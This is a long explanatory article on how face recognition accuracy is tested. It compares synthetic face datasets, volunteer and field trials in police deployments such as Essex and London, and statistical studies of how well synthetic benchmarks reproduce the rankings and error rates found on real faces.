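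The FNMR depends largely on how much the pictures of each person vary. In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran the same recogniser on several synthetic sets. At an FMR of 0.1%, it rejected 1.2% of genuine pairs in HyperFace and 35.5% in CemiFace. Since the recogniser was the same, the difference came from the images. IDEMIA (2020), a face-recognition supplier, showed in a NIST conference presentation that developers can tune a GAN's variation to reach whatever error rate they want. An FNMR from synthetic faces therefore predicts little unless the amount of variation was set using real pictures from the intended use. Boutros and colleagues recommend comparing the scores with those from a smaller real set, so the tester still has to collect some real faces.

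More variation is not always better. SynFace, an early training set, used blended identities to vary the pictures of each person. According to the 2025 review, a human would be unlikely to recognize some of the resulting pictures as the same person.

Different invented people can also look too much alike. Korshunov and colleagues measured the distance from each identity to its nearest neighbour and found less separation in every synthetic set they examined than in a real one. In Syn-Multi-PIE, Colbois and colleagues found false matches between faces that a human might also take for one person, and the worst of these matches all involved feminine-looking faces. In ControlFace10k, an extreme case from the 2025 review, pairs of pictures of different people had an average similarity score of 0.62, against 0.67 for pairs of the same person.

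A generator that produces too many near-duplicate faces undermines the plan to generate billions of impostor pairs. The near-duplicates fill the high-score tail of the impostor distribution, so a threshold set on these faces would be too strict for real people. Generating more faces would reduce the random error in the threshold but not this bias.

### A recogniser as the judge of identity

Step 5 of the Syn-Multi-PIE construction was a filter meant to remove near-duplicates. Colbois and colleagues found its side effects when they checked whether StyleGAN2 had reproduced people from its 70,000 training photographs. They generated 11,000 faces without the filter and 11,000 with it, and compared both sets with those photographs.

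Without the filter, synthetic faces closely matched the originals more often than unrelated real people normally match each other. Many of these matches were between children. Recognisers usually learn from pictures of adults and give different children similar embeddings, so a high score between two children is weak evidence of copying. The filter excluded most children from the synthetic set, because its recogniser could not tell them apart and treated each new child as a duplicate. The closest remaining matches with the originals were between faces that appeared to be East Asian. Colbois and colleagues suspected that the recogniser also performed worse on this group, perhaps because its training data included too few such faces.

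The rate of close matches now agreed with that among real people, but only when measured by this kind of recogniser. The filter had removed many of the faces that a recogniser confuses, and testers need those faces to measure how often a system confuses them. A product that could not tell one child from another would do better on the filtered set than among real families. A looser filter would keep more children but also more true duplicates, and testers could not tell the two apart from the recogniser's score alone.

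Diffusion models that generate faces from a recogniser's embedding have a related problem. The embedding defines the person, so any facial detail it omits can change from one picture to the next. Algorithms that rely on the same details as that recogniser will probably match the genuine pairs more accurately than algorithms that rely on other details, which would violate universality. Korshunov and colleagues sensibly checked their synthetic faces with a separate recogniser, but two recognisers trained on similar photographs may share the same weaknesses.

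### What newer generators change

Supporters reply that many of these faults are specific to particular generators. Colbois and colleagues attributed most of their discrepancies to StyleGAN2's limited variety and expected later models to do better. Developers have since worked on increasing variety. Among the methods that *SteerFace* lists, DCFace borrows features from additional images, MorphFace guides each image with renderings of a 3D face model, and Vec2Face makes small changes to a person's identity vector. HyperFace treats embeddings as points on a sphere and spreads them out, so the distance between identities no longer depends on chance.

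The measurements support part of this reply. In the 2025 review, MorphFace and Vec2Face combined varied pictures of each person with little overlap between genuine and impostor scores, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues still did not think the available synthetic sets should replace established benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) concluded that these two sets could support comparisons between algorithms. They proposed that future test pairs should have set amounts of diversity in both the people and the capture conditions.

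Making synthetic identities very distinct can also make a test unrealistic, because real populations include siblings and twins. The 2025 review cites a finding that Vec2Face separates its identities better than a real dataset does, partly because the real dataset includes close relatives. This separation is useful for training, but a tester would have to add relatives in the proportions found in the target population.

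Newer models still produce too little variety among images of the same person. *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (October 2026) reports this problem, along with a persistent mismatch between synthetic and real images. It describes these shortcomings as most serious for low-resolution surveillance pictures, varied poses, and faces with injuries or partial coverings.

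## The case for testing whole systems with people

A third group of testers wants to test systems with people in front of a working camera instead of with stored photographs or synthetic faces. They think accuracy is a property of a system in use, not of an algorithm. A system includes the camera, the light, the settings and the staff who act on the result, so the same algorithm can do well in one system and badly in another.

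The camera can matter far more than the algorithm. In a 2022 trial by the US Department of Homeland Security, cameras caused about 97% of the errors, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. Staff matter too. In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after software matched him to a poor image from a security camera. The city's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, not the software. Testing the software on good photographs would not have revealed either problem.

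### The Stanford protocol

*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a testing protocol that grew out of a Stanford University workshop, gives two reasons why a published result may not hold for a new customer. The customer's pictures may differ from the developer's, which is known as domain shift. Organisations also use and interpret the software's output differently, even when the pictures are identical, which the paper calls institutional shift. For example, Amazon recommended a confidence threshold of 99% for police work, but one sheriff's office said it did not use a threshold. Staff may also trust every match, ignore the software, or believe it only when it confirms what they already suspected.

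To deal with domain shift, Ho and colleagues want vendors to do three things:

- Disclose their training and test images, or at least a large random sample. To prevent a flattering selection, the vendor could publish a code computed from each image that reveals nothing about its content. The buyer would pick codes at random, and the vendor would then have to show those images.
- Let buyers and outside testers run the software on their own labelled pictures.
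- Document every change to the model or its training data, so that buyers know when to test again.

Buyers should make the purchase depend on a test in their own setting. They should set aside labelled pictures, decide beforehand what error rates they will accept, and repeat the test periodically. For a system that controls entry to a building, for example, the buyer would run the software on pictures from the building's camera and compare the answers with the list of people allowed in.

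Disclosure is probably the least useful of these demands. Privacy law may forbid it, and Ho and colleagues concede that comparing two sets of images does not measure accuracy. Testing on the buyer's own pictures does measure accuracy, but it is still a technology evaluation with better-chosen photographs, so people who favor testing on archived images could accept it without changing their position.

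The protocol departs further from archive testing when it turns to institutional shift. The most direct test would be a field experiment that compares identifications made with and without the software. Ho and colleagues warn that such experiments are expensive and ethically difficult, and that their results are hard to interpret. If convictions rise after a police force adopts face recognition, the reason may be that people trust the software too much. They therefore recommend small randomised trials that look only at immediate decisions, and give examples based on police line-ups:

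- Tell a random half of the participants that software selected the candidate picture. If they declare a match more often than the others, they are relying too heavily on the software.
- Shuffle the confidence scores among the results, to see whether users take the scores into account and whether they do so equally for all groups.
- Leave a random share of cases to the old method and compare the decisions.

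These trials show whether the software changes people's decisions. To find out whether the decisions improve, the tester also has to know who is really in the pictures.

Ho and colleagues printed a dissenting view alongside their own. In that view, governments should ban police use of face recognition outright, and questions about performance distract from the harm it does.

### The Oxford critique

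Five years later, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute took up the argument in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*. They object to using benchmark scores as high as 99.95% to justify face recognition in public places, and make three points, mostly about NIST's benchmark.

They argue that the test images are too good. Street cameras film people in sunglasses, at odd angles, in rain and in crowds. NIST's webcam pictures make up only 14% of the images and, in their view, still do not resemble street footage. NIST's use of much harder kiosk photographs addresses part of this criticism, but a traveller at a kiosk is still standing in front of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that the gap is hard to close because no large collection of pictures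 from very difficult conditions comes with known identities and demographic details.

Canmetin and colleagues also consider the test galleries too small. NIST's largest gallery holds 12 million people, whereas some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the web. This criticism is fair for tests of web-scale searches, but it matters little for police street cameras, which usually search for a few thousand people. It also supports building bigger archives, since nobody could recruit 100 million volunteers.

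London's Metropolitan Police justified its street cameras partly with a test by the National Physical Laboratory. Finally, Canmetin and colleagues object that this test included too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, even though there are concerns about police stopping schoolchildren because of the cameras.

In that test, reported in Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), the 405 volunteers were aged 12 to 76. About a quarter were 20 or younger, but all those under 18 were police cadets who came on the same day, which was also the busiest. The system found 83% of the under-20s and 90% of everyone else. Mansfield attributes the difference to a combination of age, height and crowding, since taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. The test cannot show how well the system would find a teenager on a quiet street. It also left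 out the officers who check each alert, and its comparison of ethnic groups covered only Asian, Black and White people.

Canmetin and colleagues also cite an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's earlier trials, Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (2019). Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unconfirmed matches are not necessarily wrong and the figure is a share of alerts rather than an error rate. The critique gives good reasons not to treat a benchmark score as a prediction of performance on the street, but it does not establish how much worse that performance is. Canmetin and colleagues say that research on real-world performance is missing, and they want independent researchers to have secure access to data from deployed systems.

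### Volunteers or real users

Those who favour testing with people disagree about where to do it. Some accept tests with volunteers in a simulated setting, where nobody risks arrest because of a false match. The Homeland Security trials work this way, and the US General Services Administration also recruited volunteers for its study of remote identity checks.

The other camp wants systems measured where they are used, because test volunteers have agreed to take part, while real users may be hurried, confused or unwilling. Such measurements are hard to find. The Bipartisan Policy Center reported, using data from 2023, that no independent body ran and published operational tests across different settings. Vendors and their customers did some testing but often kept the results private.

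Trials on the public also raise an ethical problem. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes ten trials by the Metropolitan Police between 2016 and 2019 that looked for people the police actually wanted. Anyone officers stopped by mistake became part of an experiment without agreeing to it. Karen Yeung, one of the study's researchers, still considers such trials an important way to learn how the technology performs.

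Results for one product suggest that the test setting matters a great deal. Essex Police, in England, uses Corsight's software to look for people on a watchlist as crowds pass its cameras. The force's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), cites Corsight's result from a Homeland Security trial. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a result for recorded street video. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports what University of Cambridge researchers found when they tested the system during a real deployment.

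| Test | People and setting | Share correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, 2022 | Volunteers at a simulated checkpoint | 99.8% |
| National Physical Laboratory, published 2026 | 401 volunteers in street video from 2022 | 89% |
| Cambridge, 2025 | 188 actors walking past police vans | 50.7% |

The 99.8% figure covers only people whose picture the camera delivered, so it leaves out most camera problems. The other two figures are easier to compare. Both tests used the force's threshold of 55 on a scale of 100, and in both, volunteers walked past cameras during real police deployments. But one took place in bright summer weather in London and Cardiff and the other in February in Chelmsford, with different cameras and possibly a different version of the software. The two percentages don't show which of these differences mattered most. A police force that had read only the laboratory's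 report would have expected to miss one wanted person in nine, but its vans may have been missing one in two.

### What a log cannot show

Measuring errors at the place of use requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who each person was. Real deployments seldom supply it.

Suppose a bank's identity check rejects 600 of 10,000 attempts. The bank can't tell from its log whether the false rejection rate is 6%, because every rejected person was a legitimate customer, or zero, because all of them were impostors.

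This problem is worse for watchlists, because a wanted person whom the system misses walks on and nobody records the miss. Jennings reports that in 76 deployments the Essex cameras scanned 2,586,230 faces and produced 350 positive alerts and four false ones. If the system finds 89% of the wanted people who pass, it missed about 43. If it finds 50.7%, it missed about 340. The force's log is compatible with both rates, and more deployments would not show which is right. After the force resumed using the cameras in 2026, Corsight announced 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Those figures are encouraging about false alerts, but they don't measure how many wanted people the system missed.

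### Seeding the crowd

Testers can get round the problem by sending people they know through the real system. The National Physical Laboratory did this during five police deployments in the summer of 2022:

1. Staff photographed each volunteer in the style of a police portrait and issued a badge with a barcode.
2. Each volunteer walked past the police cameras about ten times, among the ordinary crowd. Staff scanned the badge after each walk, which recorded who had passed and when.
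3. The police left the volunteers off the watchlist they were using that day, so the test did not interrupt their work, and saved the video.
4. The laboratory later replayed the video with the volunteers' portraits on a watchlist, alongside about 178,000 police portraits of other people. Any walk that did not produce the right match counted as a miss.
5. It also ran the video against a watchlist without the volunteers. Any match for a volunteer was now a false alert.

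The same walk therefore tests for both kinds of error. The National Physical Laboratory can also repeat the test with the saved video, as it did for Corsight's software. That later test was no longer a field trial, however, and the laboratory classes it as a technology evaluation because Corsight's software had to work with pictures from somebody else's cameras.

Seeding provides the ground truth, but the volunteers may not behave like real targets. The testers told them to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. Someone avoiding the police might stay out of that area or look down. The portraits for the Corsight test were taken on the same day as the video, whereas a real watchlist may contain pictures that are years old. Both differences probably make the system look better than it is. But Mansfield notes that compression had visibly damaged some of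 the saved video, which may have made the system look worse.

The cost of recruiting people also keeps these tests small. The laboratory tested Corsight's software with data from 401 volunteers, who made 3,988 walks. At the threshold of 55, they caused seven false alerts, all from three people. The estimated false alert rate for the full watchlist was 0.17%, with a standard error of 0.13%, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. By simple scaling, the laboratory expected one false alert per 57,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,800, close to the size Essex uses. At that rate, the 2.6 million faces in Essex would have produced about 45 false alerts instead of four. The laboratory's estimate may be too high, or the cameras may have counted many people more than once. Supporters of archives can fairly say that the test had too few impostor comparisons to give a reliable estimate.

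A trial at one site is also a weak guide to results at another, or even at the same site a week later. The system found 84% of the volunteers on Oxford Street on 7 July and 91% on 14 July. Some of that difference may be because the volunteers were different people on different days. All five days were sunny, so the test did not measure how well the system works in rain.

### Following up and auditing

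Organisations can also investigate the decisions their systems have already made. The bank in the example could contact a random 200 of the 600 people it rejected and check their identity another way, perhaps at a branch. Suppose 120 are legitimate customers, 30 are impostors and 50 never reply. Then between 60% and 85% of the sampled rejections were mistakes, depending on how many of the 50 were legitimate customers. If the sample is typical and no impostor got through, the false rejection rate is between 3.7% and 5.1%. That range is still wide, but far narrower than the zero to 6% that was possible before the follow-up.

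A police force can look for people its system missed by replaying the video at a lower match threshold. Essex Police did this after a deployment in October 2024 that had produced five alerts, one of them false. At a threshold of 40 instead of 55, the software flagged four more people. They looked like people on the watchlist, although Jennings calls the comparison "not conclusive". If all four were on it, the system had originally found only four of at least eight wanted people. A replay cannot find anyone who scored below 40 or whose face the software never detected, so it gives a minimum number of misses.

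Regular audits are cheaper, but they have to include faces that triggered no alert. Essex Police now continually reviews its alerts and their outcomes (*Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). This can reveal false alerts and unequal treatment after an alert, but not people the system missed, because they never triggered one. Checking a random sample of all the other faces would hardly help. If the system had missed 340 people among 2.6 million faces, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one of them. Auditors would do better to concentrate on faces that scored just below the alert threshold. If they checked one in ten of those faces and found 12 missed people, they could estimate that the system had missed about 120 in that range.

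Somebody still has to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and most people are poor at this with unfamiliar faces, according to written evidence to the UK Parliament. The Federation of American Scientists says that the software is often more accurate than people, and that a human reviewer may be unable to correct its mistakes because they occur on difficult pictures. A reliable audit therefore needs evidence besides the pictures, such as fingerprints or an identity document, which the police cannot collect from a passer-by who has already left.

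## Whether synthetic faces give the same rankings and error rates as real ones

Synthetic faces can be useful in a test without looking exactly like real ones. A synthetic test could rank algorithms correctly but get their error rates wrong. The correct ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between suppliers, but a bank planning for rejected customers needs to know whether the system will turn away 1% of customers or 5%.

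### The Syn-Multi-PIE results of 2021

In 2021, Colbois and colleagues compared rankings and error rates by running six systems on Syn-Multi-PIE and on the real laboratory photographs it imitates. Each version had 64 people. The systems enrolled each person from a frontal picture with frontal light and a neutral expression, then compared it with pictures in which only the light, the expression or the pose had changed. Four systems were neural networks, and the other two, Gabor and LGBPHS, used older, hand-designed image features. The table gives each system's false non-match rate (FNMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000.

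| System | Light: real / synthetic | Expression: real / synthetic | Pose: real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 42% / 43% | 46% / 46% | 66% / 67% |
| LGBPHS | 43% / 30% | 42% / 38% | 72% / 67% |
| ArcFace | 11% / 12% | 30% / 25% | 55% / 51% |
| ArcFace, retrained | 8% / 10% | 16% / 44% | 40% / 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5% / 9% | 14% / 50% | 50% / 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7% / 8% | 15% / 45% | 26% / 44% |

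In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the synthetic result is within five percentage points of the real one. For lighting, only LGBPHS differs by more than that. But five points can be a large difference for a system that makes few errors. Inception-ResNet v1 is within five points on lighting, yet its error rate nearly doubles.

Synthetic and real results agree much less on expression. Three of the four networks reject about three times as many genuine pairs when the faces are synthetic, and the ranking of the systems changes. Inception-ResNet v1 has the lowest error rate on real faces and the highest on synthetic faces. A buyer who relied on the synthetic test would have picked the original ArcFace, which rejects 30% of the real pairs, while another system rejects only 14%.

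The score statistics fit the two faults that Colbois and colleagues suspected, overly strong expression edits and lookalikes among the invented people. On synthetic faces, the average gap between genuine and impostor scores was about 70% of its size on real faces for the three networks that did badly, and 97% for ArcFace. A few lookalikes alone can have a large effect, because 64 people form only 2,016 pairs of different people. When the pose changed, Inception-ResNet v2 gave synthetic genuine pairs slightly higher scores on average than real ones, but its FNMR was 44% on synthetic faces, compared with 26% on real ones, probably because high-scoring impostor pairs had raised the threshold.

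Colbois and colleagues still concluded that the synthetic set was a good substitute that often gave similar error rates and rankings. This conclusion fits the lighting and pose results but not the expression results.

Four years later, Borsukiewicz and colleagues reviewed synthetic datasets and called Syn-Multi-PIE the most reasonable choice of three made for testing. They based this on how well one recogniser's scores separated genuine from impostor pairs. They also noted that nobody had checked these sets with many algorithms against several real benchmarks, and proposed a procedure for doing so.

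### How to compare two sets of test results

In July 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues published a comparison of 12 synthetic datasets with seven real ones, using 24 publicly available recognition models. Nine were vision transformers, a newer kind of neural network, and 15 were convolutional networks, the older standard type. Seven of the convolutional networks had been trained only on synthetic faces.

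The real datasets were the usual research benchmarks, of which Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is the oldest. CPLFW and CALFW rearrange its pictures into pairs with larger differences in pose or age. AgeDB-30 pairs photographs taken about 30 years apart, and CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles. IJB-B and IJB-C combine several photographs or video frames of each person.

For each synthetic dataset, the researchers drew 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs at random, which matches the size of most of the real benchmarks. They then computed five results for each model:

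- accuracy, the share of pairs it classified correctly, using a threshold chosen on nine-tenths of the pairs and applied to the rest
- the equal error rate, at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same
- the FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 100
- the FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1,000
- the FNMR at the threshold where no impostor pair gets through.

IJB-B and IJB-C were left out of the accuracy comparison because they do not test single pairs of pictures.

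To see how well two datasets agree, let *xᵢ* be the result of model *i* on one dataset and *yᵢ* its result on the other, with *n* models in all. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that all points lie on a rising line.

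Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. If *dᵢ* is the difference between a model's rank on one dataset and its rank on the other, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the Syn-Multi-PIE results for expression, for example, Inception-ResNet v1 drops from first place to sixth, so its *d* is 5. The other five differences are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The squares add up to 48, which gives ρ = 1 − 288/210, or about −0.37. The same calculation gives about 0.89 for lighting and 0.97 for pose.

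Neither correlation shows whether the synthetic error rates match the real ones. Suppose three algorithms reject 1%, 2% and 3% of genuine pairs on real faces and 11%, 12% and 13% on synthetic ones. Both correlations are 1, although every synthetic rate is ten percentage points too high. The mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|, measures this gap and is 0.10 here.

The fourth measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the images instead of the models' results. A neural network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the distance compares the centre and spread of the two resulting clouds of points. With a single number per picture, it would be

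(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each dataset. The full version replaces the standard deviations with matrices that also record how the numbers vary together. A distance of zero means that the two clouds have the same centre and spread. Researchers usually compute it with a network trained on general photographs, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a face recogniser.

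### Twelve synthetic datasets against seven real ones

The correlations in this table are averages over the seven real datasets and the four error measures, and exclude accuracy. The last column gives the lowest and highest Fréchet distances from the five real datasets for which the study computed them.

| Synthetic dataset | Pearson | Spearman | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.90 | 0.87 | 32–64 |
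| Vec2Face | 0.90 | 0.87 | 52–92 |
| DCFace | 0.89 | 0.77 | 37–68 |
| HyperFace | 0.83 | 0.73 | 57–99 |
| Digi2Real | 0.81 | 0.73 | 93–137 |
| CemiFace | 0.87 | 0.65 | 26–58 |
| SynFace | 0.74 | 0.61 | 125–197 |
| IDiff-Face | 0.84 | 0.59 | 57–89 |
| SFace2 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 107–176 |
| Langevin-DisCo | 0.40 | 0.40 | 61–112 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.64 | 0.03 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.46 | −0.52 | 230–352 |

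MorphFace and Vec2Face, both designed for training, come out best, while the two sets designed for testing come last. Syn-Multi-PIE's rank correlation of 0.03 means that its ranking of the 24 models is almost unrelated to their ranking on real faces, so this direct check does not support the favourable conclusion reached in 2025.

A FaceNet model trained on a fairly small dataset does clearly worse than two stronger models on real faces, but on the synthetic dataset Syn-Multi-PIE, genuine and impostor scores overlap by nearly the same amount for all three. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think that some of the dataset's genuine pairs are too different for any model to match and others are too easy, so neither kind helps to tell a good model from a bad one.

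Better models tend to rank lower on ControlFace10k, possibly because many of its supposedly different people look nearly identical. If two invented people have the same face, a better model is more likely to match them, and the test counts that as a false match.

How closely synthetic images resemble real ones is only a rough guide to how accurately they rank models. The real datasets are between 11 and 73 apart on the Fréchet measure, and ControlFace10k is far outside that range. But CemiFace ranks the models much less accurately than MorphFace does, even though it is closer to the real datasets. A tester therefore can't approve a synthetic set just because its images have realistic statistics.

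Results also differ between real benchmarks, so the researchers used the level of agreement among them as their standard. At zero false matches, each real dataset had an average rank correlation between 0.58 and 0.78 with the other real ones. The synthetic datasets MorphFace and Vec2Face reached 0.79 and 0.77. For accuracy, both had rank correlations above 0.85 with the real datasets, slightly below the agreement among the real datasets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose that a future synthetic benchmark should reach 0.9 on both correlations for accuracy, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 0.75, though they say the right figure depends on which models are tested.

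### Rankings agree better than error rates

The mean absolute errors are less encouraging. They are averages over the 24 models and the real datasets, here in percentage points:

| Result | MorphFace | Vec2Face |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Equal error rate | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 100 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| FNMR at zero false matches | 23.8 | 23.8 |

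Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the two datasets can replace real ones for measuring accuracy and equal error rate, and can be used to rank models on the other measures. The conclusion about accuracy and equal error rate is generous. An error of three percentage points is small for a model that gets 85% of pairs right, but it could double or triple the apparent failure rate of good models, which get 98% or 99% right.

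At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the false non-match rate (FNMR) measured on synthetic faces differs from the rate on real faces by 11 or 12 percentage points on average. That error is too large for a bank to plan with if it expects to reject 2% of its customers.

The largest error, at zero false matches, comes partly from how the study defines that measure. The threshold must exclude every false match, so it has to be far stricter for IJB-B, which has about eight million comparisons, than for a dataset with 3,000. The mean error against IJB-B is about 55 points. Without IJB-B and IJB-C, the average error for both synthetic datasets falls from 24 points to about 17, which is still too large for predicting an error rate.

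Testing on more pairs would not remove the differences in error rates between synthetic datasets. In the 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran one recogniser on a million genuine and a million impostor pairs from each dataset. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it rejected 9.6% of genuine pairs in MorphFace and 4.4% in Vec2Face, although these are the two best datasets for ranking.

### What 3,000 impostor pairs can show

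With 3,000 impostor pairs, an FMR of 1 in 1,000 means three false matches. If no false matches are allowed, the highest-scoring impostor pair determines the threshold. Another random draw of pairs from the same dataset could produce a noticeably different threshold and therefore a different FNMR.

A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, indicates roughly how large this effect is. If three of 3,000 independent pairs falsely match, the 95% interval for the true FMR runs from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 340. Even if none falsely match, the true rate could be about 1 in 1,000.

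The real uncertainty is larger if the same people appear in several pairs. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated a test of two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five pictures each. Three of the six methods they tried for computing confidence intervals could have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse, because those methods ignored the shared people or handled them incorrectly.

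Bootstrapping, a popular method that draws repeated random samples from the test data, can also understate uncertainty when errors are rare. Many of the samples then contain no errors, so the confidence interval can shrink to almost nothing around zero. Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, widened to account for comparisons that involve the same people.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their correlations by bootstrapping. They probably resampled the 24 models, in which case the intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of models but not on the choice of pairs. Even so, some intervals were wide. At zero false matches, intervals for single comparisons extended as low as 0.31 for MorphFace and 0.23 for Vec2Face.

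Random noise usually lowers correlations, so it is unlikely to explain the good agreement of the two best datasets. A more serious limitation is that 3,000 impostor pairs are too few to set a threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, so the study could not test whether synthetic faces rank algorithms correctly at the settings that many real systems use.

### Strong and weak models in the same test

The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Almost any test can separate a poor model from an excellent one, so a study that includes both will tend to report good agreement between results on synthetic and real faces.

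A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each test is its true quality plus an independent error specific to that test. The expected correlation between two such tests is

V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of quality among the models and E is the variance of the test-specific error. If quality has a standard deviation of five points and the error one point, the correlation is 25/26, or 0.96. If the models are much more alike, with a standard deviation of half a point, it falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The tests are equally precise in both cases.

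The 24 models varied widely. They included a network trained on SFace, an early synthetic dataset, and networks trained on Glint360K, which has 17 million real photographs. According to the 2025 review, networks get about 91% of the LFW pairs right when trained on SFace and 99.8% when trained on Glint360K.

The spread in model quality seems to have inflated some of the study's Pearson correlations. For the equal error rate, Syn-Multi-PIE had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the real datasets but a Spearman correlation of −0.10. A few very weak models probably did badly on every dataset, which raised the Pearson correlation, while the order of the rest was more or less random. The gap is smaller for CemiFace (0.97 and 0.65) and smaller still for MorphFace and Vec2Face (0.98 and 0.89), so the spread in quality probably does not explain all of the last two datasets' agreement with the real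 ones.

Tests on real faces suggest how well benchmarks agree when weak models are excluded. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 strong models, made by combining five training methods with three large sets of real photographs. The rank correlation between the models' accuracies on AgeDB-30 and CPLFW is only about 0.37. Between CPLFW and CFP-FP it is about 0.6, although both test changes in pose. A synthetic benchmark could therefore agree with real ones as well as they agree with each other on average, and still be of little help in choosing among good suppliers. No one has published the MorphFace and Vec2Face correlations for strong models alone, though they would be easy to calculate from the 24-model data.

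Some models may also have an unfair advantage because they were trained on datasets that were also under test. Of the seven models trained on synthetic faces, two learned from Vec2Face images, and others learned from HyperFace, IDiff-Face and Langevin-DisCo. Boutros and colleagues describe an older case that shows the danger. The SynFace researchers tested two models on a synthetic version of LFW that they had built. The model trained on synthetic faces got 99.98% right, and the one trained on real faces got 98.85%. On the real LFW, the order of the two approaches was reversed. A later reproduction of SynFace training reached only 84%, while a network trained on real photographs from CASIA-WebFace reached 99.5%. MorphFace did well in the 2026 study even though none of the models was trained on its images, which is some evidence that its result does not depend on such an advantage.

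### The saturation of Labeled Faces in the Wild

A benchmark of real faces can lose its value for ranking models, as LFW has. All 15 models that Wu and colleagues tested scored between 99.73% and 99.82% on it. With 6,000 pairs, that is 11 to 16 errors, so the best and worst models differ by only five errors.

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the test set. The home page of Labeled Faces in the Wild lists seven pairs that are labeled as the same person but show two different people. The maintainers have left them in so that new results remain comparable with old ones. A perfect algorithm would be marked wrong on all seven and score 99.88%. The best models are only about four pairs short of that score.

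When scores are this close, the ranking is mostly chance. The rank correlation between LFW and Hadrian is about 0.15 for the 15 models. Hadrian, a test by Wu and colleagues, pairs clean-shaven and bearded pictures of the same man. The models score between 90% and 96% on it, a range wide enough to show differences between them.

*A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025) also describes performance on LFW as saturated and traces how researchers moved to harder datasets. Agreement with LFW is weak evidence in favor of a synthetic benchmark, because strong models score so similarly on LFW that there is hardly any ranking to reproduce. The mean absolute error in accuracy between MorphFace and LFW is 4.5 points, about 50 times the range of those 15 scores.

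### Web photographs as a substitute for users

The seven real datasets are also less varied than they may seem. LFW, CPLFW and CALFW share many of their images, and IJB-C extends IJB-B, so the seven amount to four separate collections, all made for research.

Real-face test sets such as Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) consist largely of web pictures of well-known people. According to its home page, LFW has very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women, and some ethnic groups are missing altogether. Poor light, extreme poses and low resolution are also rare. The page says the dataset was published to help researchers, not to vet commercial products.

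Tests on synthetic faces modelled on celebrity pictures rank algorithms in roughly the same order as tests on real celebrity pictures. This is not very surprising, since many face generators also learned from web photographs. Neither kind of test represents a customer whose bank compares a selfie taken in a dim kitchen with a nine-year-old identity card.

Wu and colleagues show that a different kind of difficulty can substantially lower accuracy, even with good cameras. They made Hadrian and a second test, Eclipse, from police portraits with plain backgrounds and mostly frontal faces. Eclipse pairs overexposed with underexposed pictures of the same person. Average accuracy was 92.6% on Hadrian and 82.8% on Eclipse, compared with 99.8% on LFW. The models again scored about 99.8% on randomly chosen pairs from the same police portraits, so the source of the pictures did not cause the low scores.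 The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues used a recogniser to find difficult pairs, which may have lowered accuracy more for models similar to that recogniser. Still, two sets of real faces can give very different results for the same models, depending on which differences between pictures they include, so a synthetic set that agrees with one can easily disagree with the other.

### A study that would settle the question

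To find out whether synthetic faces predict results for real users, researchers would have to compare test results on synthetic faces with results on users' pictures. Remote identity checks would be a good place to start. A bank could confirm the identities of 10,000 customers without face recognition, then ask their permission to use their selfies and document photographs.

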